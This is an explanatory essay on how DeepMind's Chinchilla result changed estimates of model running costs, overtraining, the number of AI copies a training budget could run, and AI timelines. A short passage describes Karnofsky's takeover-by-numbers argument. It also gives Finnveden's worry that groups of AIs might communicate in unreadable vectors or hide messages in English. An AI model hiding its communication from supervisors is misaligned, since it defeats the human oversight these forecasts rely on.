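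Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher shrinks as inputs get longer. The 2N rule leaves out attention, in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and the memory that holds a record of those earlier tokens. Both depend on the number of layers and their width. Chinchilla has as many layers as Gopher, each half as wide, so it only halves the computation for attention and the memory. For the short inputs that the two models could accept, attention added at most a few per cent to the operations. If they could have processed 100,000 tokens, Chinchilla's advantage in operations would have fallen from 4-fold to about 2.7-fold by the end of the input.

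Size predicts running cost even less well for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. The number of operations per token depends on the active parameters, the ones that token uses, while the memory needed depends on all the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It does about half as many operations per token as Chinchilla but needs over nine times as much memory at the same precision.

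### The earlier worry about running costs

Before 2022, forecasters often assumed that a human-level model would be expensive to train but cheap to run, so its developer could deploy almost unlimited copies at once. A LessWrong writer questioned this in 2021, in *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*. Writing 750 words with GPT-3 cost 6 cents. With a thousand times as many parameters, the same text would cost $60, about as much as hiring a good human writer. The writer thought an immediate economic transformation would need something much cheaper or much smarter than people. (The post was later softened to say only that running costs might turn out to be a bottleneck.)

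Commenters objected that 6 cents was OpenAI's price, which could be far above its costs. One of them estimated that a dollar an hour would rent hardware that performs 100 trillion operations per second. GPT-3 needs about 500 billion operations per word, so 750 words would take under four seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent, nearly 60 times less than OpenAI charged. (A commenter put the gap at 250-fold, but seems to have counted one word a second where the comparison assumed 250 a minute.) By this estimate, the thousandfold larger model would write 750 words for about $1. An older post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, had estimated $2 a page from GPT-3's electricity use. Nobody keeps rented chips fully busy, so the real cost would be higher, but the $60 implied by OpenAI's price was probably much too high.

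DeepMind's result weakened the worry further, because the 2021 post's estimate was based on scaling up the parameters, in line with the Kaplan rule. Under that rule, a model a thousand times the size of GPT-3 takes about 13,000 times the training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute trains a model with 5.8 trillion parameters, only 33 times as many as GPT-3. Even at OpenAI's 2021 price, 750 words would cost $2 instead of $60, and the model would be better. However, training it would require 116 trillion tokens of text, several times more than any developer has reported using.

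Ten times the training compute makes a model 5.4 times as expensive to run under the Kaplan rule and 3.2 times as expensive under the Chinchilla rule. Because running costs still rise under Chinchilla, they remained a concern. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (June 2022) still considered models with 10 to 100 trillion parameters, which would cost 57 to 570 times as much per token to run as GPT-3. It suggested that training, and perhaps running, such models could be prohibitively expensive.

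In 2023, Google described the largest version of *PaLM 2* as significantly smaller than PaLM but trained with more compute, and listed lower serving costs among the benefits.

### Counting the cost of running a model

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users should therefore choose a smaller model than the rule gives and train it for longer.

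Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how much smaller. They fixed the loss that the developer wants and looked for the cheapest way to train and run a model that reaches it. If T is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime, the total cost in operations is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T = 6 × N × (D + T / 3).

Three tokens processed for users therefore cost as much as one token of training. When T is zero, the cheapest model is the one where α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty, with α and β standing for the exponents on N and D in DeepMind's formula. Once users arrive, 1 per cent more parameters still raises the total cost by 1 per cent, but 1 per cent more training text raises only the training part. The condition becomes

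α × size penalty = β × data penalty × (1 + T / (3 × D)).

As T grows, the developer should train a smaller model and compensate for the larger size penalty with more text. This condition has no closed-form solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically.

In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens for users. They recommend a 7-billion-parameter model instead. The table reconstructs the approximate arithmetic from DeepMind's constants.

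| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 620 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Running compute | 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Total | 10.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP |

The smaller model takes more compute to train but reduces the total for training and use by 17 per cent, according to Sardana and colleagues. The saving depends on how much the model is used. To match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model with only 100 billion tokens of use, the best size is 6 billion parameters. To match a 30-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of use, the best size is 13.6 billion, which saves 28 per cent.

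Epoch AI pointed out that this analysis relied on DeepMind's badly fitted constants, and that better constants strengthen the case for small models. With Epoch AI's constants, the best choice in the first example is a model with about 6 billion parameters trained on 760 billion tokens, and the compute saving rises to about 29 per cent. The saving is larger because a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters needs less training text under those constants, so running it accounts for more of the total compute.

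Developers call this practice overtraining. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives parameters and text the same exponent, so the earlier figures for developers with too little text also apply to models with too few parameters. A model half the compute-optimal size needs only 25 per cent more training compute to reach the same loss, but one a quarter of the optimal size needs 4.2 times as much compute as the optimal model. A model smaller than about a seventh of the optimal size cannot reach that loss with any amount of text.

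These numbers go far beyond the ratios that DeepMind tested, so Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though the larger models got at most 1,000. Loss kept falling and benchmark scores kept improving, even for the smallest model at 10,000. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of further text, so overtraining takes more text than the formula suggests.

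A developer also has to guess demand for a model before training begins. Sardana and colleagues assumed that demand depends only on the model's quality, though they noted that people may use a smaller model more because it answers faster.

### Timbers and Gwern

Finbarr Timbers, who had worked at DeepMind, was looking for a job in early 2023, and the companies that interviewed him kept saying they wanted to train a Chinchilla-optimal model. He thought most of them were making a mistake. In *Large language models aren't trained enough*, he argued that the Chinchilla rule suits researchers who want the best result for a paper, while a company with a product will spend far more on running its model than on training it.

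Timbers put the cost of training GPT-3 at $5 million and used OpenAI's price of about $8 per million tokens as the cost of running it. On those figures, running costs overtake training costs after 625 billion tokens. At 300 tokens per answer and 100 million answers a day, that takes about three weeks. Timbers mistakenly wrote 200 days, which weakened his case. OpenAI's price overstates the cost of running the model, but counting operations gives a similar answer. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and running it uses as much compute as training did once it has processed 900 billion tokens, which takes about a month at that rate.

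His evidence that small models can catch up was less clear. In Meta's first Llama release, the model with 65 billion parameters reached a loss of 1.7 after 600 billion tokens, and the one with 33 billion reached it after 800 billion. But the smaller model also used about a third less training compute to get there. The larger model had seen only nine tokens per parameter at that point, so the comparison mostly shows that the larger model was still undertrained.

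When *Large language models aren't trained enough* appeared on LessWrong, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, replied that Timbers was answering the wrong question. Gwern argued that people who care about running costs want the best model that fits their budget, regardless of its size during training. They may get it by training a large model and then shrinking it, for example through quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, or distillation, which trains a small model to match a large one's probabilities for every possible next token.

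Gwern supposed that a compute-optimal model might have a loss 10 per cent lower than an overtrained small one and lose 1 or 2 per cent of that to quantization, which would leave a clear gain. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives much smaller gaps. With the same training compute, a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size has a loss only 0.9 per cent higher than Chinchilla's, and a model a tenth of the size has a loss 2.7 per cent higher. Cutting each parameter from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model's memory to a quarter, so on these numbers quantizing Chinchilla would do about as well as overtraining a model a quarter as large. Timbers had also anticipated part of the objection: a developer can quantize or distil an overtrained model too.

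Distillation is the better argument for Gwern's side, though the early evidence for it was mixed. In the discussion of the 2021 post, the post's writer cited Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model that lost most of its advantage when researchers distilled it into a model a fifth of the size. The commenter on the other side replied that the researchers could discard 99 per cent of the model and still keep a third of the advantage. Distillation is a bargain for a company that is training a large model anyway, but a company that only wants a small model may do better to spend the money on training that.

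Developers ended up combining long training runs with distillation. Google trained Gemma 2 9B by distillation from a larger model, using 8 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 per parameter.

Another commenter agreed that Timbers's argument applied to the models of 2023 but thought that later systems, which would have to learn quickly from little new data, might need to be even larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The person who shared the essay concluded that forecasts of what companies will build need revising if they rely on the Kaplan or Chinchilla rules, because both rules assume that nobody will run the model much.

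### How far developers now overtrain

The number of training tokens per parameter rose quickly across Meta's largest models. According to Databricks' *How long should you train your language model*, it was about 20 for Llama 1 65B in February 2023, almost 30 for Llama 2 70B, and over 200 for Llama 3 70B. The ratios are much higher for small models. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3 8B and 6 trillion for OLMo 3 7B, which is about 1,900 and 860 per parameter.

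Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected the figures for 257 models in November. The second column below gives their medians for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The other columns show what such ratios imply under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula.

| Parameters | Median tokens per parameter | Size, compared with a compute-optimal model of equal loss | Training compute, compared with that model | Use at which this size is the cheapest, as a multiple of training tokens |
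|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 6,800 | 20% | 13 × | 21 × |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 | 26% | 3.6 × | 9 × |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 | 39% | 1.6 × | 4 × |

By this calculation, a typical model with 7 billion parameters uses less total compute than the compute-optimal model of equal loss once it has processed about 5.5 trillion tokens for its users. It would have to process about 67 trillion for 7 billion parameters to be the size that minimizes total compute. A widely downloaded model might reach that, but most developers of small models probably pick a size that fits on a phone or a single chip and train it for as long as their budget allows, rather than aiming for that minimum. The formula also overestimates how much extra text helps at these ratios, so the extra training compute is probably higher than the table shows.

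The median for mixture-of-experts models is 1,640 tokens per active parameter, but it is hard to say how overtrained these models are, because the ratio depends on whether inactive parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 400 per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio. The medians also include only models whose developers publish both parameter and training-token counts, and the leading American companies mostly don't publish both for their best models.

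Running costs now influence which training methods researchers consider worthwhile. Huang and colleagues tested a change to the standard design that increases training compute by about 20 to 27 per cent but adds almost nothing to the compute needed to generate a token. They found that using the same extra compute to train a larger standard model would have lowered the loss slightly more. They still recommend their method when model size is fixed, because the larger model would need more compute for every token it generated.

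The case for overtraining has also grown stronger as models use more tokens on each problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) examines models that make several attempts at every question, and finds that this favours small models trained for longer. In Sardana and colleagues' terms, ten attempts per question multiply the tokens generated for users by ten. A model that needs little compute per token can therefore still need a lot per answer. A model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters that writes 100,000 tokens to solve a problem uses at least 1.4 × 10^16 operations, about 50 times as many as Gopher would need for a 500-token answer.

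## How many copies a training budget could run

When a company finishes training a model, it can run the model on the chips it used for training. Forecasters used this to estimate how many copies of an advanced AI could be at work soon after somebody first trained one. A copy here means one stream of text that the model writes while working on one task. The number of copies depends on how much text the developer trained on, not on the model's size. DeepMind's finding that models needed far more text therefore implied far more copies.

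### Three tokens for each training token

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and the finished model needs about 2 × N operations for each token it reads or writes. A developer who spends the training budget a second time, on running the model, can therefore process

6 × N × D / (2 × N) = 3 × D

tokens. N cancels because a larger model costs more to train and more to run in the same proportion. Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same compute to train, but that compute would run Gopher for only 900 billion tokens and Chinchilla for 4.2 trillion.

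The formula also works for mixture-of-experts models if N counts only the active parameters. Overtraining raises D for a given budget, so the same budget could process more tokens when running the model. Reinforcement learning adds to the training budget without raising D, so a developer who uses as much compute for it as for ordinary training could process 6 × D tokens instead of 3 × D.

The number of tokens is proportional to D, so it grows as C^0.27 under the Kaplan rule and C^0.5 under the Chinchilla rule. With 10,000 times the compute, the Kaplan rule gives 12 times as many tokens and the Chinchilla rule 100 times.

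The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training took. Chips that trained a model in T seconds can run it at 3 × D / T tokens per second. *Counting AGIs* (2024), a LessWrong post that compares several such estimates, puts GPT-3's training time at 35 days. At that figure, the same chips could have run GPT-3 at about 300,000 tokens per second. A developer who trains faster needs more chips and can run more copies at once, but for a shorter time before they use as much compute as training did.

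### Steinhardt's estimate for 2030

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, worked out how much a language model of 2030 could do with its own training budget. To compare this with human work, he assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. GPT-3's training budget is enough to run the model for 900 billion tokens. A person would need 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 years, to think through that many tokens without stopping, and more than four times as long working 2,000 hours a year.

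The speed of human thought is uncertain. According to Steinhardt's source, people think in clipped phrases, and writing those phrases out as full sentences would give about 4,200 words a minute. Using that speed would divide all his results by eleven. He kept to 380 words a minute because it is close to the speeds at which people read and listen.

For 2030 he combined two forecasts of the largest training run to get 10^28 FLOP, about 33,000 times GPT-3's compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so 33,000 times the compute means about 180 times the tokens. That gives roughly 620,000 years. He then multiplied by 4, because GPT-3 was about four times too large for its budget, and got 2.5 million years.

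Since the tokens a budget can buy are always three times the training tokens, this figure contains a hidden claim about data. Multiplying GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens by 180 and by 4 gives 216 trillion, which is six times what Alibaba used for Qwen3 and a little more than the top of Epoch AI's range for usable text on the indexed web. (The Chinchilla rule applied directly to 10^28 FLOP gives 183 trillion, because GPT-3 was closer to 3.4 times too large.)

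Under the Kaplan rule, 33,000 times the compute would have required only 17 times as much text, with no undertraining to correct. The forecast would have been about 57,000 years, so DeepMind's result raised it more than fortyfold.

Steinhardt knew that text might run out, and he looked at how far that could move the number. If high-quality text were a hard limit, Epoch AI's 2022 projections implied that training sets would grow only eightfold by 2030, so the 180 would become 8. If developers trained on generated text instead, the number could rise. Suppose a model writes 32 chains of reasoning for each example and only five are good enough to train on. Each training step then costs as much as 8.4 ordinary passes through the model instead of 3, so the training budget is larger relative to the cost of running the model, and the 180 becomes about 300. He settled on 100 and published an estimate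 of 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. (By his own arithmetic a factor of 100 gives about 1.4 million, a small difference beside that range.)

He also expected the model to work at five times human speed, so the 1.8 million years of work would take 2.4 months. It would take about 39 million people working normal hours to do as much in that time.

### Why the estimates differ

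Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had published a much larger number in 2022. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he supposed that a human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each with the same compute.

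In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden (2023) put the world's stock of AI chips at 4 × 10^21 operations per second and imagined a developer using a quarter of it for a year, with half of that capacity wasted. Under the Chinchilla rule, this run would train a model with about 11 trillion parameters, which the same chips could then run at about 23 million tokens per second. Tom Davidson, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, applied a similar formula in a spreadsheet to training runs of several sizes, each lasting about four months.

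The table puts these estimates in the same units. The third column shows one third of the tokens each budget could process, and the last column uses Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute.

| Estimate | Training compute | Implied training tokens | Years of work at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.3 trillion | 3,400 |
| Davidson, a run of about GPT-4's size | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 14 trillion | 160,000 |
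| Steinhardt, 2030, before allowing for data limits | 10^28 FLOP | 216 trillion | 2.5 million |
| Finnveden | 3 × 10^28 FLOP, half of it wasted | 220 trillion | 2.6 million |
| Davidson, a run 10,000 times larger | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 1,400 trillion | 16 million |
| Karnofsky | 10^30 FLOP | 28,000 trillion | 320 million |

Steinhardt and Finnveden agree almost exactly because they arrived at nearly the same amount of training text, although one started from forecasts of training runs and the other from a count of chips. Davidson's larger run follows the same square-root rule.

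Karnofsky's figure is higher even after adjusting for its training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, 10^30 FLOP would train a model with 91 trillion parameters, and running that model at human speed would take 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second, 15 times what he allowed. That would have given him about 21 million copies. Karnofsky was using Bio Anchors, in which a longer horizon increases the compute needed to train on each data point but not the compute needed to run the model, so a fairly small model can use an enormous training budget. Finnveden's formula includes a term for the horizon. He left it at one token per data point for his main estimate, and Davidson set it at 1.5 for the runs in the table.

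Most of the remaining disagreement is about how future models will learn. Reinforcement learning has moved somewhat closer to Karnofsky's picture, since a model may now write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more generous assumption in 2024. He accepted that the Chinchilla rule makes models larger as budgets grow, but he expected better algorithms to cancel the increase in running costs, as had happened between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If the cost per token stays flat, the number of tokens a training budget could generate grows in proportion to compute instead of its square root. *Counting AGIs* quotes his forecast of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

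The number of copies also depends on the speed assumed for each. Finnveden's 23 million tokens per second could come from 2.3 million copies running at Davidson's speed of 10 tokens per second, or from about 500,000 at Finnveden's speed of 50.

### A workforce on the day training ends

Karnofsky wanted to show that AIs no cleverer than people could be dangerous through their numbers alone. Several hundred million copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more chips, so he treated that number as a starting point.

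Davidson used the numbers to argue for a fast takeoff, meaning a short interval between AI that does some human work and AI that does all of it. In his report for Open Philanthropy, AI can readily automate a set of tasks only if it is capable enough and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does them. When many copies can run, the second condition is easy to meet, and AI can automate tasks soon after it becomes capable of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises his forecast as about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

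In the 2023 80,000 Hours interview *How quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson guessed that by the time AI could replace the staff of an AI laboratory, the chips that trained it could immediately run 100 million copies. By the method in his spreadsheet, that takes a training run of about 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP on the equivalent of 3,300 trillion tokens. He expected that so many AI researchers working on efficiency would bring a thousandfold improvement within a year unless people deliberately slowed down.

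A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the more compute the decisive model takes to train, the more copies its developer can run afterwards. If a future model takes a hundred million chips to train and fewer than a hundred to run, its developer could run "millions of GPT-7s" as soon as training ends. People who think advanced AI will take a lot of compute to train should therefore expect it to arrive later but more abruptly.

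A company with twice the chips can run twice as many copies, and it can also train a better model that gets more done with the same running compute. Epoch AI describes this as a source of increasing returns that human workers don't have. If ten times the training compute saves about ten times the running compute on a task, as Epoch AI's earlier work suggests with much uncertainty, then doubling both kinds of compute quadruples the output. Epoch AI expects this trade-off to hold over only a few factors of ten, and it assumes in its modeling that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work.

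### Many mediocre AIs before a brilliant one

Finnveden drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same arithmetic. If the world can always produce at least 23 million tokens per second from the best model it can afford to train, AI can matter even when each token is worth little. Suppose 10,000 people work on frontier AI research, together putting in 10,000 seconds of thought every second. The AIs would match them once a token was worth 1/2,300 of a researcher's second. AI should therefore overtake people in total research output while each piece of its thinking is still poor by expert standards.

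On this view, the first AIs to transform research will think for a very long time, split problems into small parts, and generate many candidate solutions before choosing one. Finnveden thought this would make them easier to supervise than a single brilliant mind of equal productivity. Each step would be small enough for a person to follow, and people could judge a proposed action by reading the reasons for it, without trying it out.

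Finnveden listed several ways this could fail. Developers might train whole groups of AIs together, which might then learn to communicate in vectors no person can read, or to hide messages in ordinary English. AI might also be far better than people at some tasks and useless at others, so automation would proceed one task at a time. And the argument depends on quantity making up for quality. If it can't, people will do most of the research until AI is good enough, and AI will then overtake them by a huge margin. He expected any easier period to be short, and valuable mainly if people used the weaker AIs to gain time or make progress on alignment.

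Part of Finnveden's prediction, that AI systems would make up for a lack of insight with a greater volume of thinking, has come true. A reader commenting on the post cited a leading system on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, that used a median of 2.6 million tokens per repair. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute would need 87 hours to get through that many, and a good programmer could make most of the repairs in far less time.

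### What a count of copies leaves out

*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* argued in June 2022 that AI is hard to clone because a single model needs dozens of chips just to store its parameters. This is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to run one copy, but much less so for the company that trained the model. The company already has thousands of chips, and all the copies on one group of chips can share a single set of parameters.

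Copies can't share the memory that holds their own work. Nesov estimated in 2025 that a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, might generate about 50,000 tokens per request while keeping a record of about 100,000. For a model with Chinchilla's design, that record would take about 260 gigabytes per copy, nearly twice as much as the parameters. Newer designs store far less, but the record still limits how many copies fit on a chip. Generating text one token at a time also leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Epoch AI assumed in 2025 that OpenAI used between 5 and 30 per cent of its chips' capacity when running models. At those rates, if a developer used 40 per cent in training, the budget would cover between an eighth and three-quarters of 3 × D tokens, though running the model at lower precision recovers part of the loss.

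Running more copies also doesn't make any one of them think faster. If a proof needs a thousand steps and each depends on the one before, a million copies can't finish it sooner than one copy, unless they find a shorter route. Finnveden found that the best published speed for PaLM was about 34 tokens per second, only four times Steinhardt's figure for human thought. The LessWrong post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that language models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they are much better at working in parallel.

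Developers can trade some copies for speed. Steinhardt calculated that spreading one model over more chips makes it k² times faster but cuts its total output by a factor of k. If k is 5, his 2030 model would go from 5 times human speed to 125 times, and its copies would together do 360,000 years of work in three days. He based this on how the calculations divide among chips, but the speeds Finnveden collected were far below what the same kind of analysis had predicted for Chinchilla.

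Copies of one model also share its blind spots. If a model always misunderstands a certain kind of question, asking it a million times won't help. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success, but somebody has to recognise it. Large numbers of copies are therefore most useful in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argues that identical copies should nonetheless work together better than people do, because anything one learns through further training can be passed to all the others. Commenters disagreed about how well that would work between models with different specialities.

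People would also have to supervise the copies. Steinhardt guessed that his 2030 model could do several days of human-equivalent work before it got stuck. At five times human speed, it would need a check every several hours. If each of a million copies needed an hour of a person's attention a day, they would occupy 125,000 full-time supervisors.

The last difficulty is that a company might not use its training chips to run copies at all. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* asks where the company would then train its next model. It guesses that a laboratory uses about 60 per cent of its compute to serve customers, 30 per cent to train its next model and 10 per cent for experiments. Automated researchers would have to take compute from the experiments they were meant to run, which makes sense only if their ideas are better than those of the best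 people already there. This is a good objection to the fastest versions of Davidson's takeoff, but a weaker one to Karnofsky's argument, since serving customers also means running a very large number of copies.

### OpenAI's copies in 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* made the first careful count for a real company. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for running its models, enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5. A second estimate, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, gave around 20 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

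The forecasters had used the training budget to estimate how much compute a company would have for running copies, and the estimate proved much too low. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much text it used to train GPT-5, but if it used as much as Alibaba did for Qwen3, the training budget would cover 3 × D, or 108 trillion, tokens. OpenAI's chips could process that many in under six days. Davidson had expected the chips that trained GPT-5 to run 3 million copies at 10 tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI used to serve its models could run about 22 million.

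One reason is that GPT-5 is smaller than Davidson expected. He assumed that GPT-4 had about 500 billion parameters and that GPT-5 would have ten times as many. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 uses 50 billion to 300 billion parameters for each token. OpenAI also has far more chips for running models than any single training run would occupy for a year.

### Reasoning models use more tokens per task

At 380 words a minute, a person processes about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by that gives 80 million digital workers. But this treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a human one, and a reasoning model often writes many pages to solve a problem that a person would solve with much less thought.

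Epoch AI also used tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. A person thinks at a rate of about 30,000 tokens an hour, so GPT-5 needed between 3 and 33 times as many. On that basis, OpenAI could run between 2.4 million and 24 million AI workers. Combining both methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 was able to do, so the estimate does not mean that they could fill 7 million jobs.

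The same correction applies to the earlier forecasts. If Steinhardt's 2030 model used as many tokens per task as GPT-5, his 1.8 million years of work would shrink to between 55,000 and 540,000 years. But the ratio depends on the task. GPT-5 translates a document with far fewer tokens than a person would think while doing the same job. Longer reasoning is also part of the reason these models can do harder tasks at all, so a developer who limited it could run more copies, but each would be less capable.

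We can also check Karnofsky's estimate against the compute used per hour of work. GPT-5 running at human speed needs only about 1 to 5 trillion operations per second, at least 20 times less than the 10^14 he allowed. Counting the tokens it actually uses on an hour-long software task gives a range of 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14. His guess, which he based on the human brain, is near the top of that range. If each worker instead needed the brain's 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI could run only about 100,000 workers, a small fraction of Epoch AI's estimate.

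### Forecasts in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still reasons from the training budget. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he expects the resources used to train a powerful AI to be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he says matches the clusters projected for about 2027. To illustrate the risks, he imagines a country of 50 million geniuses. Five million copies at ten times human speed would process about 420 million tokens per second, roughly twice what OpenAI could handle in 2025. That volume is therefore plausible for a company's whole stock of chips, but much harder to reach with the resources of one training run on text. Even with 50 trillion training tokens and a 100-day run, 3 × D / T is only 17 million tokens per second. Neither figure allows for the extra tokens that reasoning takes.

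*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counts only agents that can work a 40-hour week without waiting for a person's next instruction. It predicts that the number today's chips can sustain is "much lower than you think" but will grow faster than people expect.

How fast the number of copies grows depends on which models are counted. Under the Chinchilla rule, when a company quadruples its training compute, the new model's training budget could generate twice as many tokens if used to run that model. The growth is much faster for a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year. At both rates, a company could run about 50 times as many copies of a model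 good enough for a particular job each year as it could the year before, if it kept using the same share of its compute to run models.

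## Whether the result meant advanced AI would come sooner or later

DeepMind's result gave forecasters some reasons to expect advanced AI sooner and others to expect it later. The effects that can be estimated are a few years at most. By the end of 2022, some forecasters expected advanced AI much sooner than they had before, but mostly for other reasons.

Nardo drew eight conclusions in a September 2022 essay and ranked the four about when advanced AI would arrive as the least certain. One was that, in forecasts based on the brain, the result raises the compute needed for a model of fixed size about tenfold. The others were that developers could improve their models immediately, that further progress might be slower than OpenAI's formula had suggested, and that models could learn much more from each token.

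### Better models from the same budget

The simplest argument for an earlier date is that developers had been wasting compute and could now stop. A laboratory could make its next model better without inventing anything or raising more money, so every later level of ability should arrive sooner too.

As Hilton had pointed out, though, the gain changes a forecaster's predicted date only if it exceeds the progress they already expected. In 2022 nobody had a good measurement of how fast language model training was improving, so the argument was hard to settle.

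In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later estimated from the published results of 231 models that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Most of those models used less than 10^22 FLOP, a range in which the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas have similar slopes. DeepMind's discovery therefore probably contributed little to the trend, so the trend is a fair baseline for measuring the discovery.

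Ho and colleagues also calculated how much less compute a developer following the Chinchilla rule would need to match one following the Kaplan rule. The reduction was 1.75-fold for models of GPT-2's size and fourfold for models of PaLM's size. The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is close to the reduction that DeepMind's badly fitted constants give for PaLM, and Ho and colleagues published a month before Epoch AI's replication, whose constants give a reduction of about 1.7-fold.

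*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that DeepMind's rule made a typical notable model of 2023, which it assumes used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 3.7 times more efficient. That is about two of the nearly twelve doublings in efficiency since 2012 that the paper accounts for. About eight and a half came from the change from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, today's standard design. The 3.7-fold estimate assumes that developers had been following the Kaplan rule exactly. Nardo's data show that they were somewhere between the two rules, so the real gain was smaller.

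The table shows how long researchers would ordinarily take to find a saving of 1.7-fold or fourfold, at four rates of progress. The slowest rate is the one Cotra assumed in Bio Anchors. The next comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the third from Ho and colleagues, and the fastest from a later Epoch AI estimate.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to gain 1.7-fold | Time to gain fourfold |
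|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 24 months | 63 months |
| 2.1-fold | 9 months | 22 months |
| 2.7-fold | 6 months | 17 months |
| 3.0-fold | 6 months | 15 months |

At the measured rates, DeepMind's discovery equaled six months to two years of ordinary progress. It came 26 months after OpenAI published the Kaplan rule, so even the largest estimate doesn't put the field ahead of its usual pace.

The discovery looks more impressive against Cotra's slower rate, at which she would have expected a 1.7-fold gain in the two years before DeepMind published. If researchers had found nothing else in that time, a fourfold saving would still be 2.4 times the gain she expected, enough to bring her date forward by about a year.

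A developer can also switch to the Chinchilla rule only once, and gets nothing more from the rule after that. The developer's advantage over a competitor who keeps following the Kaplan rule still grows with scale, so a chart of that advantage would show steady progress for years. Anyone who extends a trend that includes this gain is assuming that researchers will keep making discoveries of similar size.

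### Slower returns from more text

The argument for a later date is that OpenAI's formulas had overstated the gains from scaling. nostalgebraist made this argument in the first LessWrong discussion of the paper, starting from the point, at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, where OpenAI's own formulas contradicted each other. In those formulas, loss fell faster with compute than with the amount of training text, but it could not fall below the limit set by the text.

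nostalgebraist explained the meeting point by two benefits of adding parameters. A larger model learns faster from the text it sees, and it can eventually reach a lower loss. As models grow, the first benefit fades, because the learning curves of very large models all have nearly the same shape. Only the second remains, and progress then follows the flatter curve. nostalgebraist suspected that this change explained the bend in DeepMind's own results, where extra compute began to help less at large scales.

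Even the flatter curve might have been too steep, if OpenAI's learning-rate schedule made small datasets look worse than they were. OpenAI stopped each run when the model stopped improving on text it hadn't been trained on. With small datasets, this happened while the learning rate was still high.

This explanation now looks somewhat weaker. Porian and colleagues later found that the learning-rate schedule explained little of OpenAI's mistake about model size. Their finding doesn't concern the data curve directly, but it gives some reason to doubt that the schedule distorted that curve much. The bend is also weak evidence for the explanation, because any lower limit on loss would produce a bend.

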